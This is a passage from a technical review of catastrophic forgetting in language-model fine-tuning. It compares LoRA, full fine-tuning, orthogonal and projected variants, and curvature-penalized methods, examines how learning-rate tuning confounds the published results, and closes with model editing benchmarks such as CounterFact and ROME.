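If a lower learning rate can make full fine-tuning forget less at the same level of learning, the effect should also appear within a single method. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each on conversations with an assistant. They trained each model at a range of learning rates until it overfitted, and tracked its average score on six tests of general ability. At any given training loss, the models trained at higher rates had lost more general ability.

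Rofin and colleagues also varied the length of a single training step. They measured drift as the angle between the main directions of the model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning. Drift grew roughly in proportion to the step's length, but each further increase in length lowered the loss by less.

Longer steps can reach the same loss sooner but move the model further from where it began. Suppose a short step lowers the loss by 1 unit and turns the activations by 1 degree, while a step twice as long lowers the loss by 1.5 units and turns them by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 3 units then takes three short steps or two long ones. If the turns add up, the short steps turn the activations by 3 degrees in total and the long steps by 4.

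Either LoRA or full fine-tuning can therefore look destructive in a comparison simply because its best learning rate for the target task produces long steps. The gap between the two methods may also depend on the base model. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of the pretraining of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting jumped at the point where the developers had begun to lower the pretraining learning rate. Rofin and colleagues attribute the jump to greater curvature.

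Rofin and colleagues matched *training* loss, however, and models that fit their training conversations equally well may not handle new ones equally well. They acknowledge that their results don't show how to balance forgetting against performance on unseen examples. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did examine performance in the target domain, and found that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the loss of general ability while keeping target performance comparable.

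A small learning rate did not remove the loss in every case, so Lin and colleagues also tried LoRA, model averaging, a penalty on the squared size of the weights or of their change during fine-tuning, and a new method that changes how much each token counts in the training loss. The new method gave the best balance, but none of the methods, including LoRA, eliminated the trade-off.

### The evidence that still favours LoRA

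Several later experiments have LoRA ahead on retention, but they differ a great deal in how well they match success on the target.

*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) trained Llama-2-7B on 100,000 maths questions, with a learning-rate sweep for each method and three repeated runs. Before training, the model averaged 63.5% on five tests of commonsense and science. With Adam, full fine-tuning reached 61.7% on GSM8K and averaged 56.8% on those five tests, while rank-8 LoRA reached 59.6% and averaged 57.7%. LoRA therefore scored about two points lower on maths and about one point higher on the other tests, but full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate might have produced the same result.

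With Muon, LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on both measures. It reached 59.6% on GSM8K and kept 56.9%, while full fine-tuning reached 57.4% and kept 55.4%. Qu and colleagues think this is because Llama-2-7B was pretrained with Adam, and changing the optimizer disturbs what the model has learned, especially when the updates are strong. If so, LoRA helps by limiting the disturbance from a mismatched optimizer. A trainer who is free to use Adam gets no such benefit, because full fine-tuning with Adam kept almost exactly as much as LoRA with Muon and scored two points higher on maths.

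Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, matched the target more closely. They trained RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, on six classification tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning had equivalent accuracy, then measured the loss on a sample of its pretraining text. LoRA forgot less on all six. In a sweep on one of the tasks, though, LoRA at high learning rates forgot more than full fine-tuning, with no gain in accuracy to show for it. They set this sweep against a single fully fine-tuned baseline, so it doesn't reveal what a lower rate would have done for full fine-tuning. (They report less forgetting under LoRA for Llama-2-7B as well, but those models came from Biderman and colleagues and add no independent evidence.)

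In *Least but not Last* (2026), the method that forgot more differed between datasets. On one, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning (a forgetting score of 6.6 against 5.3), even though both were about 93% accurate. On another, LoRA was more accurate (90.1% against 87.6%) and forgot less (0.4 against 2.7).

#### Learning tasks one after another

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports the most striking difference. Pandey trained BERT, another small, older language model, on four classification tasks in sequence, and measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on each earlier task by the end of training. Across five runs, forgetting averaged 19.9 percentage points for full fine-tuning and 0.6 for LoRA. However, full fine-tuning still had higher final accuracy across the four tasks, at 64.5% compared with 59.5%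 for LoRA.

These figures can also be used to estimate how much each method learned before any forgetting. A model can forget only the first three of the four tasks, so the average accuracy just after training on each task was about 64.5 + ¾ × 19.9 = 79.4% for full fine-tuning and 59.5 + ¾ × 0.6 = 60.0% for LoRA. Each task has two possible answers, and always giving the more common one would also average about 60%.

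LoRA may therefore have forgotten little because it learned almost nothing. Its learning rate was probably too low. Pandey used 0.00002 for both methods, whereas Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA needs roughly ten times the rate of full fine-tuning.

Pandey also froze different shares of the weights and found that forgetting fell sharply once more than about 95% were frozen. Training only the final classification layer caused almost as little forgetting as LoRA. Pandey takes this as a sign that freezing weights, rather than low rank itself, protects earlier tasks. That may be right, but a model that barely learns the new task would also forget little.

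Shuttleworth and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence. After each task, they merged the LoRA update into the weights and started a new adapter. Both methods did equally well on the first task, so this time LoRA had clearly learned. Performance on earlier tasks then fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning at every rank, and the lowest ranks did worst. They attribute this to the strong new singular directions that LoRA adds with each task.

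#### Images

LoRA's best result outside programming comes from an image model. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) trained CLIP, which can classify pictures without task-specific training by comparing them with short captions, to recognise pet breeds, textures, traffic signs or types of land in satellite images. It used the same four learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning, with three runs of each. It measured retention as the share of CLIP's original accuracy on CIFAR-100, a general set of small photographs, that remained after fine-tuning.

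At the learning rates with the best validation accuracy, full fine-tuning scored 88.3% on pets and kept 21.8% of the original ability, while LoRA scored 89.9% and kept 97.7%. On textures, full fine-tuning scored 71.8% and kept 21.4%, while LoRA scored 71.2% and kept 85.0%. The two methods' accuracies are close enough on these tasks to compare retention, but not on traffic signs, where LoRA reached only 80.8% and full fine-tuning reached 94.6%.

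On the satellite images, full fine-tuning had 55.0% retention even at the lowest learning rate in the sweep, 0.000003, while LoRA had 86.4% retention and 95.2% accuracy. This is the strongest evidence against the view that LoRA's advantage comes only from a badly chosen learning rate for full fine-tuning.

Xia did close the gap another way, by averaging the original weights with the fully fine-tuned ones. This raised retention on the satellite task from 43.9% to 90.8% and left accuracy at 94.5%. LoRA was slightly more accurate but slightly worse at retention, so full fine-tuning can roughly match LoRA with one extra step after training.

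The two methods in this comparison also differ in which weights they change. Xia's LoRA changed only the attention layers' query and value matrices, a final projection and the classifier, whereas full fine-tuning changed the entire image encoder. The location of the change evidently matters, because when Xia trained only the encoder's last block at a high learning rate, the weights moved further than under full fine-tuning at a moderate learning rate, yet the model kept 83.8% of its ability instead of 22.3%. Some of LoRA's advantage may therefore come from leaving the other matrices unchanged.

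### Does a higher rank forget more?

Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learned more and forgot more as its rank rose, and they suggest adjusting the rank to balance learning against forgetting. Qu and colleagues, using Adam and a fixed learning rate, also found that forgetting increased steadily with rank. Liu and colleagues, however, report that a larger rank generally gives a better trade-off.

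These findings are compatible because a higher rank learns and forgets more over a fixed amount of training, but can still forget less at a fixed target score. The 2024 runs on raw code, which all used the same learning rate, show both effects. After 20 billion tokens, the rank-64 model solved 19.6% of HumanEval and scored 62.6% on the retention tests, while the rank-256 model solved 22.4% and scored 61.7%. But after 8 billion tokens, the rank-256 model had solved 20.8% and scored 63.0% on retention, better than the rank-64 model's final result on both measures.

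In other experiments, the learning rate changes along with the rank. High-rank LoRA becomes unstable at high learning rates, so researchers often have to use lower ones. For programming questions, Biderman and colleagues used a rate of 0.0002 at ranks 16 and 64 but halved it at rank 256 because the loss spiked. After four epochs, rank 256 solved 49.8% of HumanEval and rank 64 solved 41.7%, with nearly identical retention. Some of that advantage could come from the lower rate. When Liu and colleagues reproduced the 2024 pattern, rank 64 forgot more than rank 256, mainly because rank 256 had diverged at the highest learning rate and they had to use a lower one.

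The scale factor s = α/r, which multiplies the update, also complicates comparisons across ranks. Setting α = 2r keeps the scale at 2 for every rank, but fixing α at 8 shrinks it from 1 at rank 8 to 1/32 at rank 256. Shuttleworth and colleagues tried both conventions and got equivalent accuracy on the target task, but noticeably more forgetting with α = 8. Biderman and colleagues found that α = 2r was crucial for target scores at high ranks and that a higher learning rate did not make up for a smaller α.

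The optimizer can reverse the trend at lower ranks. In Qu and colleagues' experiments with Muon, forgetting fell as the rank rose to about 32 to 64, then increased quickly. They suggest that a very low rank forces Muon to disturb more of what the model knows, while at a high rank LoRA behaves increasingly like full fine-tuning with the wrong optimizer.

If a higher rank improves the frontier, full fine-tuning should have the best frontier, since it has no limit on rank. Liu and colleagues found this for maths. But on the programming questions, LoRA at rank 256 kept far more than full fine-tuning at the same score.

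### The comparison that is missing

For maths on Llama-2-7B, full fine-tuning did better than LoRA in the fairest test so far. People who tune only for the target score will still often see less forgetting with LoRA, which is useful because many people never measure retention. But this is a weaker claim than the usual one, that the limit on rank itself protects the model.

The obvious way to test that claim is on programming questions, by training Llama-2-7B on Magicoder with full fine-tuning at several learning rates below 0.00005 and measuring both coding and retention at every checkpoint. LoRA scored 49.8% on HumanEval with 63.1% retention. If full fine-tuning at one of these lower rates matched that result, the learning rate would account for the largest advantage that LoRA has shown on a language model. If none did, low rank would have a benefit on programming questions that lowering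 the learning rate can't provide. The experiment would also need a larger coding test, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and a gap of two or three points is about four of them.

Such a test should also train the same matrices under both methods. Biderman and colleagues came close by putting LoRA on every linear layer, but Pandey and Xia put it only on the query and value matrices. The models should be bigger too, since none of these comparisons of forgetting goes beyond 7 billion parameters. Most of the numbers come from Llama-2-7B, which dates from 2023.

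## Do orthogonal, projected and norm-bounded updates do better than plain LoRA?

Two 2026 studies reported conflicting results on orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT). Huang and colleagues found that OFT gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting among the parameter-efficient methods they tested. Li and colleagues later found that plain LoRA usually forgot least, and that neither OFT nor HRA, the version built from reflections, had a consistent advantage. Both groups trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths, so the difference has to come from how they trained the model, what they measured, or chance.

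### Where OFT's lead comes from

Huang and colleagues measured retention with a "general" score, the average of IFEval, Natural Questions and the reasoning puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard. OFT with blocks of 32 raised the maths score by 11.63 points and lowered the general score by 2.60. LoRA at rank 8, which trains slightly more parameters, gained 7.17 points in maths and lost 7.75 on the general score. OFT's better retention in this comparison therefore can't be explained by it learning less maths.

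The other sizes tell a less tidy story:

| Method | Trainable parameters | Maths | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 35.3% | 47.0% |
| OFT, blocks of 16 | 8.5 million | 42.3% | 42.6% |
| OFT, blocks of 32 | 17.6 million | 46.9% | 44.4% |
| OFT, blocks of 64 | 35.7 million | 46.2% | 36.0% |
| OFT, blocks of 128 | 71.9 million | 47.8% | 37.0% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 10.1 million | 42.3% | 41.7% |
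| LoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 million | 42.5% | 39.2% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40.4 million | 44.9% | 34.9% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 80.7 million | 45.4% | 38.2% |

Increasing the block size from 32 to 64 lowered general ability by 8.4 points without improving maths. LoRA was also erratic, losing more at rank 16 than at rank 32. Huang and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

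OFT with blocks of 16 and LoRA at rank 4 reached the same maths score, and OFT kept only 0.9 points more general ability. OFT with blocks of 64 scored 0.9 points higher than rank-32 LoRA in maths but 2.2 points lower in general ability. Most of OFT's advantage on this task therefore comes from a single run with blocks of 32.

That run also stands out less on other tests. Huang and colleagues checked some of the models on six further benchmarks, where blocks of 64 averaged 60.8% and blocks of 32 averaged 60.0%. OFT still scored higher than LoRA, with blocks of 16 averaging 60.9% against 55.9% for rank-4 LoRA. But one of the six benchmarks, GSM8K, is also a maths test, and leaving it out cuts the gap by about half, to 2.4 points.

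The evidence for OFT is stronger in medicine. When the same model was trained on medical questions, OFT with blocks of 64 and LoRA at rank 32 both scored 49.5% on the target task, but OFT's general score was 3.6 points higher.

On the smaller Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, the maths comparison is hard to use because LoRA lowered the model's score at every rank, from 27.8% before training to between 24.1% and 25.9%. PiSSA lowered it to 0.7%. These results suggest a bad configuration more than a bad parameterization, and the learning rate is an obvious possible cause. Huang and colleagues used 0.0002 for every parameter-efficient method. When Li and colleagues tuned PiSSA on Qwen2.5-7B, they chose 0.00003, about a seventh of that.

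Some of the people who wrote this benchmark, including Zeju Qiu, Weiyang Liu and Bernhard Schölkopf, also developed OFT. People usually know how to set up their own method better than its rivals, so the comparison may favor OFT, but the overlap isn't a reason to doubt the scores themselves, and the code is public.

#### The gap shrinks under reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to compare OFT (blocks of 32), LoRA (rank 8) and full fine-tuning. When they trained Qwen on maths, the three methods scored within 1.0 point of each other on maths and within 0.7 points on general ability. All three general scores were slightly above the original model's. Under SFT, the same OFT and LoRA configurations had differed by 4.5 points on maths and 5.2 on general ability.

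The ranking also changed between settings. On Qwen, OFT kept the most general ability in both subjects. Its lead in medicine was 4 points, although no method gained as much as one point on the medical target there. On Llama, OFT kept the least in maths, at 50.0% compared with 52.2% for each of the other two methods, and LoRA kept the most in medicine.

OFT has a different small advantage in a longer run. Between steps 200 and 500, the share of maths problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell by 1.5 percentage points with OFT, 2.9 with LoRA and 4.9 with full fine-tuning. These are averages over three tests, one of which has only 30 problems, where the losses were one, two and three problems.

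### What tuning changes, and what it leaves open

Li and colleagues compared LoRA, DoRA, PiSSA, MiLoRA, OFT and HRA. For maths, they trained each method on 20,000 examples at five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001, with three runs per setting. They picked the rate with the best accuracy on 1,000 development problems. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on 200 Wikipedia articles.

The comparison of six methods covered twelve settings: two language models trained on maths at three update sizes, the same two models trained on coding at one size, and an image generator trained to draw a particular cat at four sizes. LoRA forgot least in nine settings, and OFT, MiLoRA and HRA forgot least in one each. The average ranks, where 1 means the least forgetting, were 1.58 for LoRA, 2.75 for DoRA, 4.58 for OFT and 5.25 for PiSSA.

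The maths results for LoRA and OFT show how much the chosen rate matters:

| Model and update size | LoRA: rate | LoRA: GSM8K | LoRA: rise in loss | OFT: rate | OFT: GSM8K | OFT: rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, small | 0.001 | 83.07% | 0.0237 | 0.0003 | 83.35% | 0.0105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medium | 0.00001 | 83.22% | 0.0020 | 0.0003 | 82.92% | 0.0182 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, large | 0.00003 | 83.65% | 0.0038 | 0.0001 | 83.50% | 0.0088 |
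| Llama-3.1-8B, small | 0.0003 | 70.84% | 0.0285 | 0.0003 | 71.42% | 0.0371 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medium | 0.0003 | 71.65% | 0.0372 | 0.0003 | 71.34% | 0.0740 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, large | 0.0003 | 71.90% | 0.0486 | 0.0001 | 71.75% | 0.0366 |

In the four rows where the learning rates differ, the method with the lower rate forgot less. That method was LoRA in two rows and OFT in the other two. Learning rates aren't directly comparable between the two methods, but the pattern within each method is similar. From the small to the medium size on Qwen, LoRA's selected rate dropped a hundredfold, its forgetting dropped about twelvefold, and its accuracy hardly changed.

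Accuracy on Qwen varied so little across learning rates that choosing a rate by accuracy was close to choosing at random. Liu and colleagues criticised the earlier comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning for also relying on target scores. Tuning each method's learning rate separately is fairer than using one rate for all, but it doesn't by itself compare the methods across their full range of trade-offs between target scores and side effects.

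Li and colleagues plotted frontiers over every rate and size, using development accuracy. LoRA and DoRA appear on them repeatedly. OFT has many of the best points for Llama, while PiSSA has none for either model. OFT therefore looks better on the frontiers than in the count of nine out of twelve.

Still, there is some evidence for LoRA that a lucky choice of rate can't explain. On Llama maths at the small and medium sizes, both methods used a rate of 0.0003 and reached similar accuracy, and LoRA forgot less. The same happened in coding. On Llama, OFT scored two points higher than LoRA on a stricter version of HumanEval and about the same on another set of Python problems, but raised the Wikipedia loss by 0.0250 compared with LoRA's 0.0107. (On Qwen, coding scores barely improved under any method, so the retention scores there say little.)

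#### Why the two studies may differ

These equal-rate results also mean that a shared learning rate can't fully explain why Huang and colleagues found the opposite. They trained for four passes through 50,000 long worked solutions, ten times as many example passes as Li and colleagues used. A method that does little damage in a short run could still do a lot in a longer one.

The retention measures also differ. A model has to write answers in the expected form to do well on the general score, but measuring loss on Wikipedia text doesn't require it to write any. OFT might preserve the model's tendency to answer in a usable form while changing its predictions of ordinary prose more than LoRA does. Measuring both on the same trained models would settle this with little extra work.

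The image experiments show the same kind of reversal. Li and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.2-klein-base-4B on 28 objects, which LoRA and OFT reproduced about equally well. Pictures for unrelated prompts changed less under LoRA at all four sizes. But when the model was tested on removing noise from ordinary photographs, OFT had the lower loss at three of the four sizes.

OFT changed unrelated pictures about four times as much as LoRA did with blocks of 128, and about three times as much with blocks of 256. These runs may be a poor test of orthogonality, though, because Li and colleagues used the approximate version, OFTv2. In the image model, its transforms were up to 11% away from the nearest true rotation. In the language models, the gap stayed below 0.2%.

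HRA's rise in loss had looked fairly small partly because HRA was undertrained. On Llama maths, it did best at a learning rate of 0.001, the highest in the grid, so Li and colleagues later tried higher rates. At the smallest size, a rate of 0.003 raised GSM8K accuracy from 67.6% to 70.2%, close to LoRA's 70.8%, but the rise in loss also grew from 0.034 to 0.055, about twice LoRA's.

### Does keeping the singular values help?

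OFT guarantees that the singular values of each matrix stay the same. This guarantee is useful only if other methods change those values and the changes do harm. Li and colleagues tested both assumptions.

They start with a way to measure the disturbance. Write the fine-tuned matrix as W* = U* diag(s*) V*ᵀ, where s* lists its singular values, and let s₀ be the original list. Among all matrices with the original singular values, the closest to W* is

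W_R = U* diag(s₀) V*ᵀ,

and its distance from W* is exactly ‖s* − s₀‖. Dividing that distance by the size of the update gives the part of the update that no rotation or reflection of the inputs and outputs could reproduce.

For a small random update to a square n by n matrix, this ratio is the 1/√n given earlier. For any m by n matrix, it is 1/√max(m, n), which is 0.8% for a 4096 by 14,336 matrix. Li and colleagues prove that this also holds for low-rank updates, provided their directions are random.

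Many real updates come close to random ones. On Qwen, the ratio for LoRA was about 1% at the medium and large sizes, but 20.5% at the small size with a learning rate of 0.001. LoRA therefore nearly preserves singular values at moderate learning rates, but nothing prevents it from changing them at high ones.

The more telling test replaced W* with W_R, which restores the original singular values after LoRA training. If changed singular values caused the forgetting, the replacement should undo much of it. In the largest Llama model trained with LoRA, it reversed about 0.0025 of the 0.049 rise in loss. Across 108 trained language models, it never changed maths accuracy by more than 1.3 points.

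The angles between the rows of each matrix, which OFT also preserves, don't predict retention well either. On Llama at the largest size, PiSSA changed the angles less than LoRA did, yet its loss rose more in all three runs.

Huang and colleagues explain OFT's results differently, based on the model's internal activations. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same general questions, rotated one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible, and measured the remaining mismatch. In one representative part of the network, the mismatch averaged 0.13 for OFT, 0.16 for full fine-tuning, 0.18 for LoRA and 0.44 for PiSSA.

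Across 20 trained models and eight locations, the mismatch correlated with forgetting at 0.71. PiSSA has extreme values of both, which probably raises that figure; the rank correlation is 0.57. Full fine-tuning had a smaller mismatch than LoRA but forgot slightly more. The mismatch may be a useful symptom of damage, but it doesn't show that orthogonality prevented the damage.

### Protecting the strongest directions

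Another experiment by Li and colleagues points to where the damage sits. They split the singular components of each matrix into three groups by size, then returned one group at a time to its original directions. With B as the restored group, the edited matrix is

W = Σ_{i in B} s₀ᵢu₀ᵢv₀ᵢᵀ + Σ_{i not in B} s₀ᵢu*ᵢv*ᵢᵀ.

In all 42 configurations tested, restoring the strongest third reduced forgetting more, on average, than restoring either of the other thirds. The configurations covered all six methods and included the image generator. The size of the change being undone doesn't fully explain this result, because in 17 configurations restoring one of the weaker thirds moved the weights further but reduced forgetting less.

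The edit's effect on the target task varies widely. For LoRA on Qwen at the largest size, it removed about two thirds of the forgetting and lowered maths accuracy by one point. On Llama, it removed about half of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 27 points. With PiSSA, which starts training in the strongest components, it removed nearly all maths ability on both models. Where accuracy collapses, the edit may have reduced forgetting mostly by undoing the training.

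Projected methods prevent training from changing the strongest directions from the start, on the assumption that the model can learn the task through others. This might work even where restoring those directions after training would ruin task performance, because training can adapt to the restriction.

#### OPLoRA

Xiong and Xie tested OPLoRA on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with separate runs for commonsense questions, maths and Python. After each run they scored the model on three tests from other areas. With 128 protected components, OPLoRA beat LoRA on average on both the target and held-out tests in all six comparisons.

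OPLoRA retained only slightly more than LoRA. Its average score on the three held-out tests was 2.0 points higher for Llama-2-7B trained on maths and 0.4 to 0.8 points higher in the other experiments. Most of the 2.0-point gain came from one science test, on which OPLoRA scored 67.3% and LoRA 62.2%. MiLoRA, which doesn't protect any components once training starts, scored 67.1% on the same test. When Llama-2-7B was trained on commonsense reasoning, OPLoRA with 16 protected components had exactly the same three held-out scores as LoRA, which is unlikely if the two models were trained separately.

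Xiong and Xie didn't tune the baselines. They used one learning rate per task for all methods, either 0.0002 or 0.0003. When they trained Qwen on commonsense data at 0.0002, PiSSA's score on a set of Python problems fell to 0.6% and MiLoRA's to 2.6%, while LoRA scored 58.6%. Li and colleagues, who trained the same model on maths, chose rates between 0.00001 and 0.00003 for PiSSA and MiLoRA. The collapses are therefore weak evidence of how either method performs when set up well.

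OPLoRA's lead over LoRA might also reflect the shared learning rate. Projection can only shrink an update, so at the same rate OPLoRA may have changed the model a little less. Sweeping the learning rate for both methods would show whether OPLoRA still beats LoRA trained at a lower rate. OPLoRA takes modestly longer to train, at 6 hours 12 minutes on commonsense compared with 5 hours 13 minutes for LoRA.

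Xiong and Xie also report that methods whose updates lay more in the strongest directions retained less. They measured this overlap for six methods, in a single first-layer matrix. PiSSA had by far the highest overlap, but it was also the method most likely to have had the wrong learning rate.

#### KeepLoRA

KeepLoRA (Luo and colleagues, 2026) likewise keeps updates out of the principal subspace of the original weights. Huang and colleagues included it in their benchmark at rank 8, with the same learning rate as the other methods. When Qwen was trained on maths with KeepLoRA, it scored 40.5% on maths, two points below LoRA, and 43.8% on general ability, 4.5 points above LoRA. When trained on medicine, the model kept all of its original general ability but ended slightly worse at medicine than before training.

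The restriction seems to have prevented learning as well as forgetting. KeepLoRA did even worse on maths with Llama, where its score fell from 27.8% before training to 15.2% and it also lost 12.3 points of general ability.

VeRA makes a similar trade between learning and retention without a protected subspace. It is designed mainly to save parameters, and trains only small scaling vectors around fixed random matrices. It scored 39.4% on Qwen maths, one point below KeepLoRA, and its general score was 47.3%, 3.5 points above KeepLoRA's.

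### Penalizing the sensitive weights

The strongest directions of a matrix aren't necessarily the ones that existing abilities depend on. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, measure that dependence instead. Their method, LaLoRA, estimates curvature, meaning how sharply the loss on old data would rise if a weight moved, and charges more for moving the sensitive weights. In its simplest form the training loss is

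task loss + (λ/2) Σⱼ Fⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼ⁰)².

The θ's are the entries of LoRA's two factors, A and B, and θ⁰ are their starting values. Fⱼ is the squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to entry j, summed over batches of old data. The penalty for moving an entry with an F of 4 is 100 times the penalty for moving one with an F of 0.04 the same distance. This is elastic weight consolidation applied only to the adapter, so it can run on one graphics processor.

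LoRA initializes B at zero, so the gradient for A is initially zero, and so is its F. The simple penalty therefore constrains only B. As B grows, changes to A start to affect the outputs, but the penalty still doesn't constrain them because it was fixed before training. Sliwa and colleagues also try estimates that include interactions between weights.

The LaLoRA paper trains a Llama model on maths and reports a better trade-off between learning and retention than methods that use activation patterns or singular vectors to decide what to protect. Raising λ increases retention and reduces learning, so one method can cover a range of trade-offs. LaLoRA worked even with very little stand-in data for the original training set, which is useful because outsiders rarely have that set. Plain LoRA over a range of learning rates is the demanding baseline for such a method, since lowering the rate also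 trades learning for retention and needs no stand-in data.

### Limiting the size of the update

Neither Huang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues included a method with a cap on the size of the update, such as NB-LoRA or Wi and Park's spectral clipping. But Huang and colleagues did shrink updates after training, which tests whether they had grown larger than the task required. For full fine-tuning and LoRA-type methods they used

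W(α) = W₀ + α(W* − W₀),

with α between 0 and 1. A smaller α often restored general ability while keeping much of the gain on the target.

In OFT, multiplying the generator Q by √α shrinks the rotation. For Qwen fine-tuned on maths with blocks of 32, α = 0.3 lowered the maths score from 46.9% to 45.8% but raised general ability from 44.4% to 48.6%. A milder reduction, with a coefficient of 0.4, improved both scores over the unshrunk model, to 48.1% and 47.5%.

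Huang and colleagues also tried ordinary blending of the weights on the same OFT model. At α = 0.3 it gave 43.9% on both measures, and they conclude that the shrinking should respect the geometry of OFT. But the two versions also shrink the update by different amounts. For a small rotation, scaling by √0.3 keeps about 55% of the update, while ordinary blending keeps 30%.

Models saved partway through training followed a worse curve than models made by shrinking the final update. This is mildly encouraging for norm-bounded training, because it suggests that a smaller update isn't equivalent to a less trained model. It also means that benchmark rankings based on final models can mislead, because shrinking might improve each method by a different amount.

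### How rarely anyone checks

Most papers that introduce a fine-tuning method don't show whether it would still do better than the alternatives once each method was tuned. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers and found no comparison that documented all four of the controls they looked for: repeated runs, separately chosen learning rates, a list of the rates tried, and comparable training conditions.

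Only 13 papers listed the learning rates they tried for both the new method and its main baseline. Seven documented choosing the rate separately for each method, but three of those made the choice using the reported test data or a dataset they didn't name. Of the 40 papers that compared a new method with plain LoRA on standard text-generating models, two documented choosing the rates separately and three documented repeated runs.

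A paper may have used a control without documenting it. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether 53 papers had selected learning rates separately, and found only four that clearly hadn't. They also relied on AI-assisted readings of the papers and checked where those readings disagreed, so they could have missed mistakes that the readings shared.

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Learning Rate Matters*, from another set of 64 studies. According to Li and colleagues, 46 of those studies reported a fixed learning rate, and LoRA and its variants had similar peak scores on the target once each method had its own tuned rate.

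## What does model editing show about constrained weight changes?

Model editing aims to change only one stored fact or a list of them, so editing methods with very different constraints often get nearly every edit right. Several experiments can therefore compare constraints at almost equal edit success, which is rare in capability fine-tuning.

Many of them use CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) compiled for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. (Kevin Meng, the lead author, is not the Meng of PiSSA.) An edit might move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. The main scores are:

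- *Edit success*: the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer, Paris, a higher probability than the old one, Seattle.
- *Paraphrase success*: the same share when the prompt has different wording.
- *Neighbourhood score*: the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as other Seattle landmarks, on which the model still prefers the old answer. This is a demanding kind of locality score.

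Researchers also run general benchmarks after many edits. Each CounterFact metric compares only two answers, so a model that editing has ruined will score about 50% on all of them. An edit success of 50% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that half the edits worked.

### Limits on the weights and limits on the outputs

The simplest constraint is a cap on how far each weight may move. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, trained BERT on new facts subject to

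|θⱼ − θⱼ⁰| ≤ δ for every weight j,

where θ⁰ holds the original weights. Whenever a training step pushed a weight past the cap, the program moved it back.

Before editing, the model answered 50.5% of the test facts correctly. Zhu and colleagues then changed 32 facts by training only the last of its twelve blocks. Without a cap on the weight changes, the model gave 82.5% of the new answers but only 1.1% of the unmodified ones. With the cap, it gave 77.8% of the new answers and 43.4% of the unmodified ones. They chose the cap, δ, to maximize the average of the two accuracies, so edit success isn't equal in the two runs, but it differs by only about five points, while retention differs by 42.

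The cap on weight changes protected unmodified facts much less when there were more facts to change. With 512 new facts, training the same block gave 69.9% accuracy on those facts and 14.7% on the unmodified ones. Adding unmodified facts to every training batch made little difference.

*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) argues that even a tiny change in the weights can produce completely different outputs. De Cao et al. trained a second network to take an edit request and the resulting gradient as input and output a weight change. One version limited the L2 norm of the change, which is the Frobenius norm taken over all the weights at once. The other limited KL(original ‖ edited), the KL divergence between the two models' outputs, on other inputs.

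For a BERT model that judges whether claims are true, the results at nearly equal success were:

| Constraint | Edit success | Other predictions kept | Paraphrase success |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the weight change | 99.1% | 45.1% | 99.0% |
| KL divergence on other inputs | 98.8% | 98.1% | 82.7% |

The same editor did far better with an output constraint than with a weight constraint, but this direct comparison makes weight constraints look worse than they have to be. De Cao and colleagues also applied Zhu and colleagues' cap on weight changes to all layers of the same model. This made every edit, kept 94.1% of other predictions and changed the predictions for 83.3% of paraphrases. When their own KL editor could repeat its update until the edit worked, it also made every edit, kept 97.8% of other predictions and changed the predictions for 81.6% of paraphrases. It therefore kept only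 3.7 percentage points more of the other predictions than a reasonable weight constraint did.

The KL editor was also trained and tested on claims from the same dataset, which gave it an advantage. A KL limit may be less effective on prompts unlike the ones it covers. MEND, an editor from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), also trains with a KL term on other examples. When Meng and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated facts fell only from 24.2% to 24.1%. But MEND's neighbourhood score on CounterFact was 37.9%, compared with 78.1% for the unedited model. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris may leave answers on unrelated topics unchanged and still alter many answers about other places in Seattle.

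### The smallest disturbance that writes a fact

Meng and colleagues took a different approach with ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. They first looked for the place where the model recalls a fact. They added noise to the subject's name, so that the model lost the answer, then restored one internal activation at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. In GPT-2 XL, this pointed to the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name. (Feed-forward layers, unlike attention, process each token separately.)

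ROME treats the second weight matrix W of such a layer as a lookup table. The input is a *key*, k, which identifies the subject, and the output is a *value*, v = Wk, which carries the information the model retrieves about that subject. The edit requires a key k\* for the Space Needle and a value v\* that makes the model answer Paris. ROME gets k\* by averaging the input to W over texts with random words before the subject's name. It finds v\* by gradient descent, with a KL term that keeps the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to the originals.

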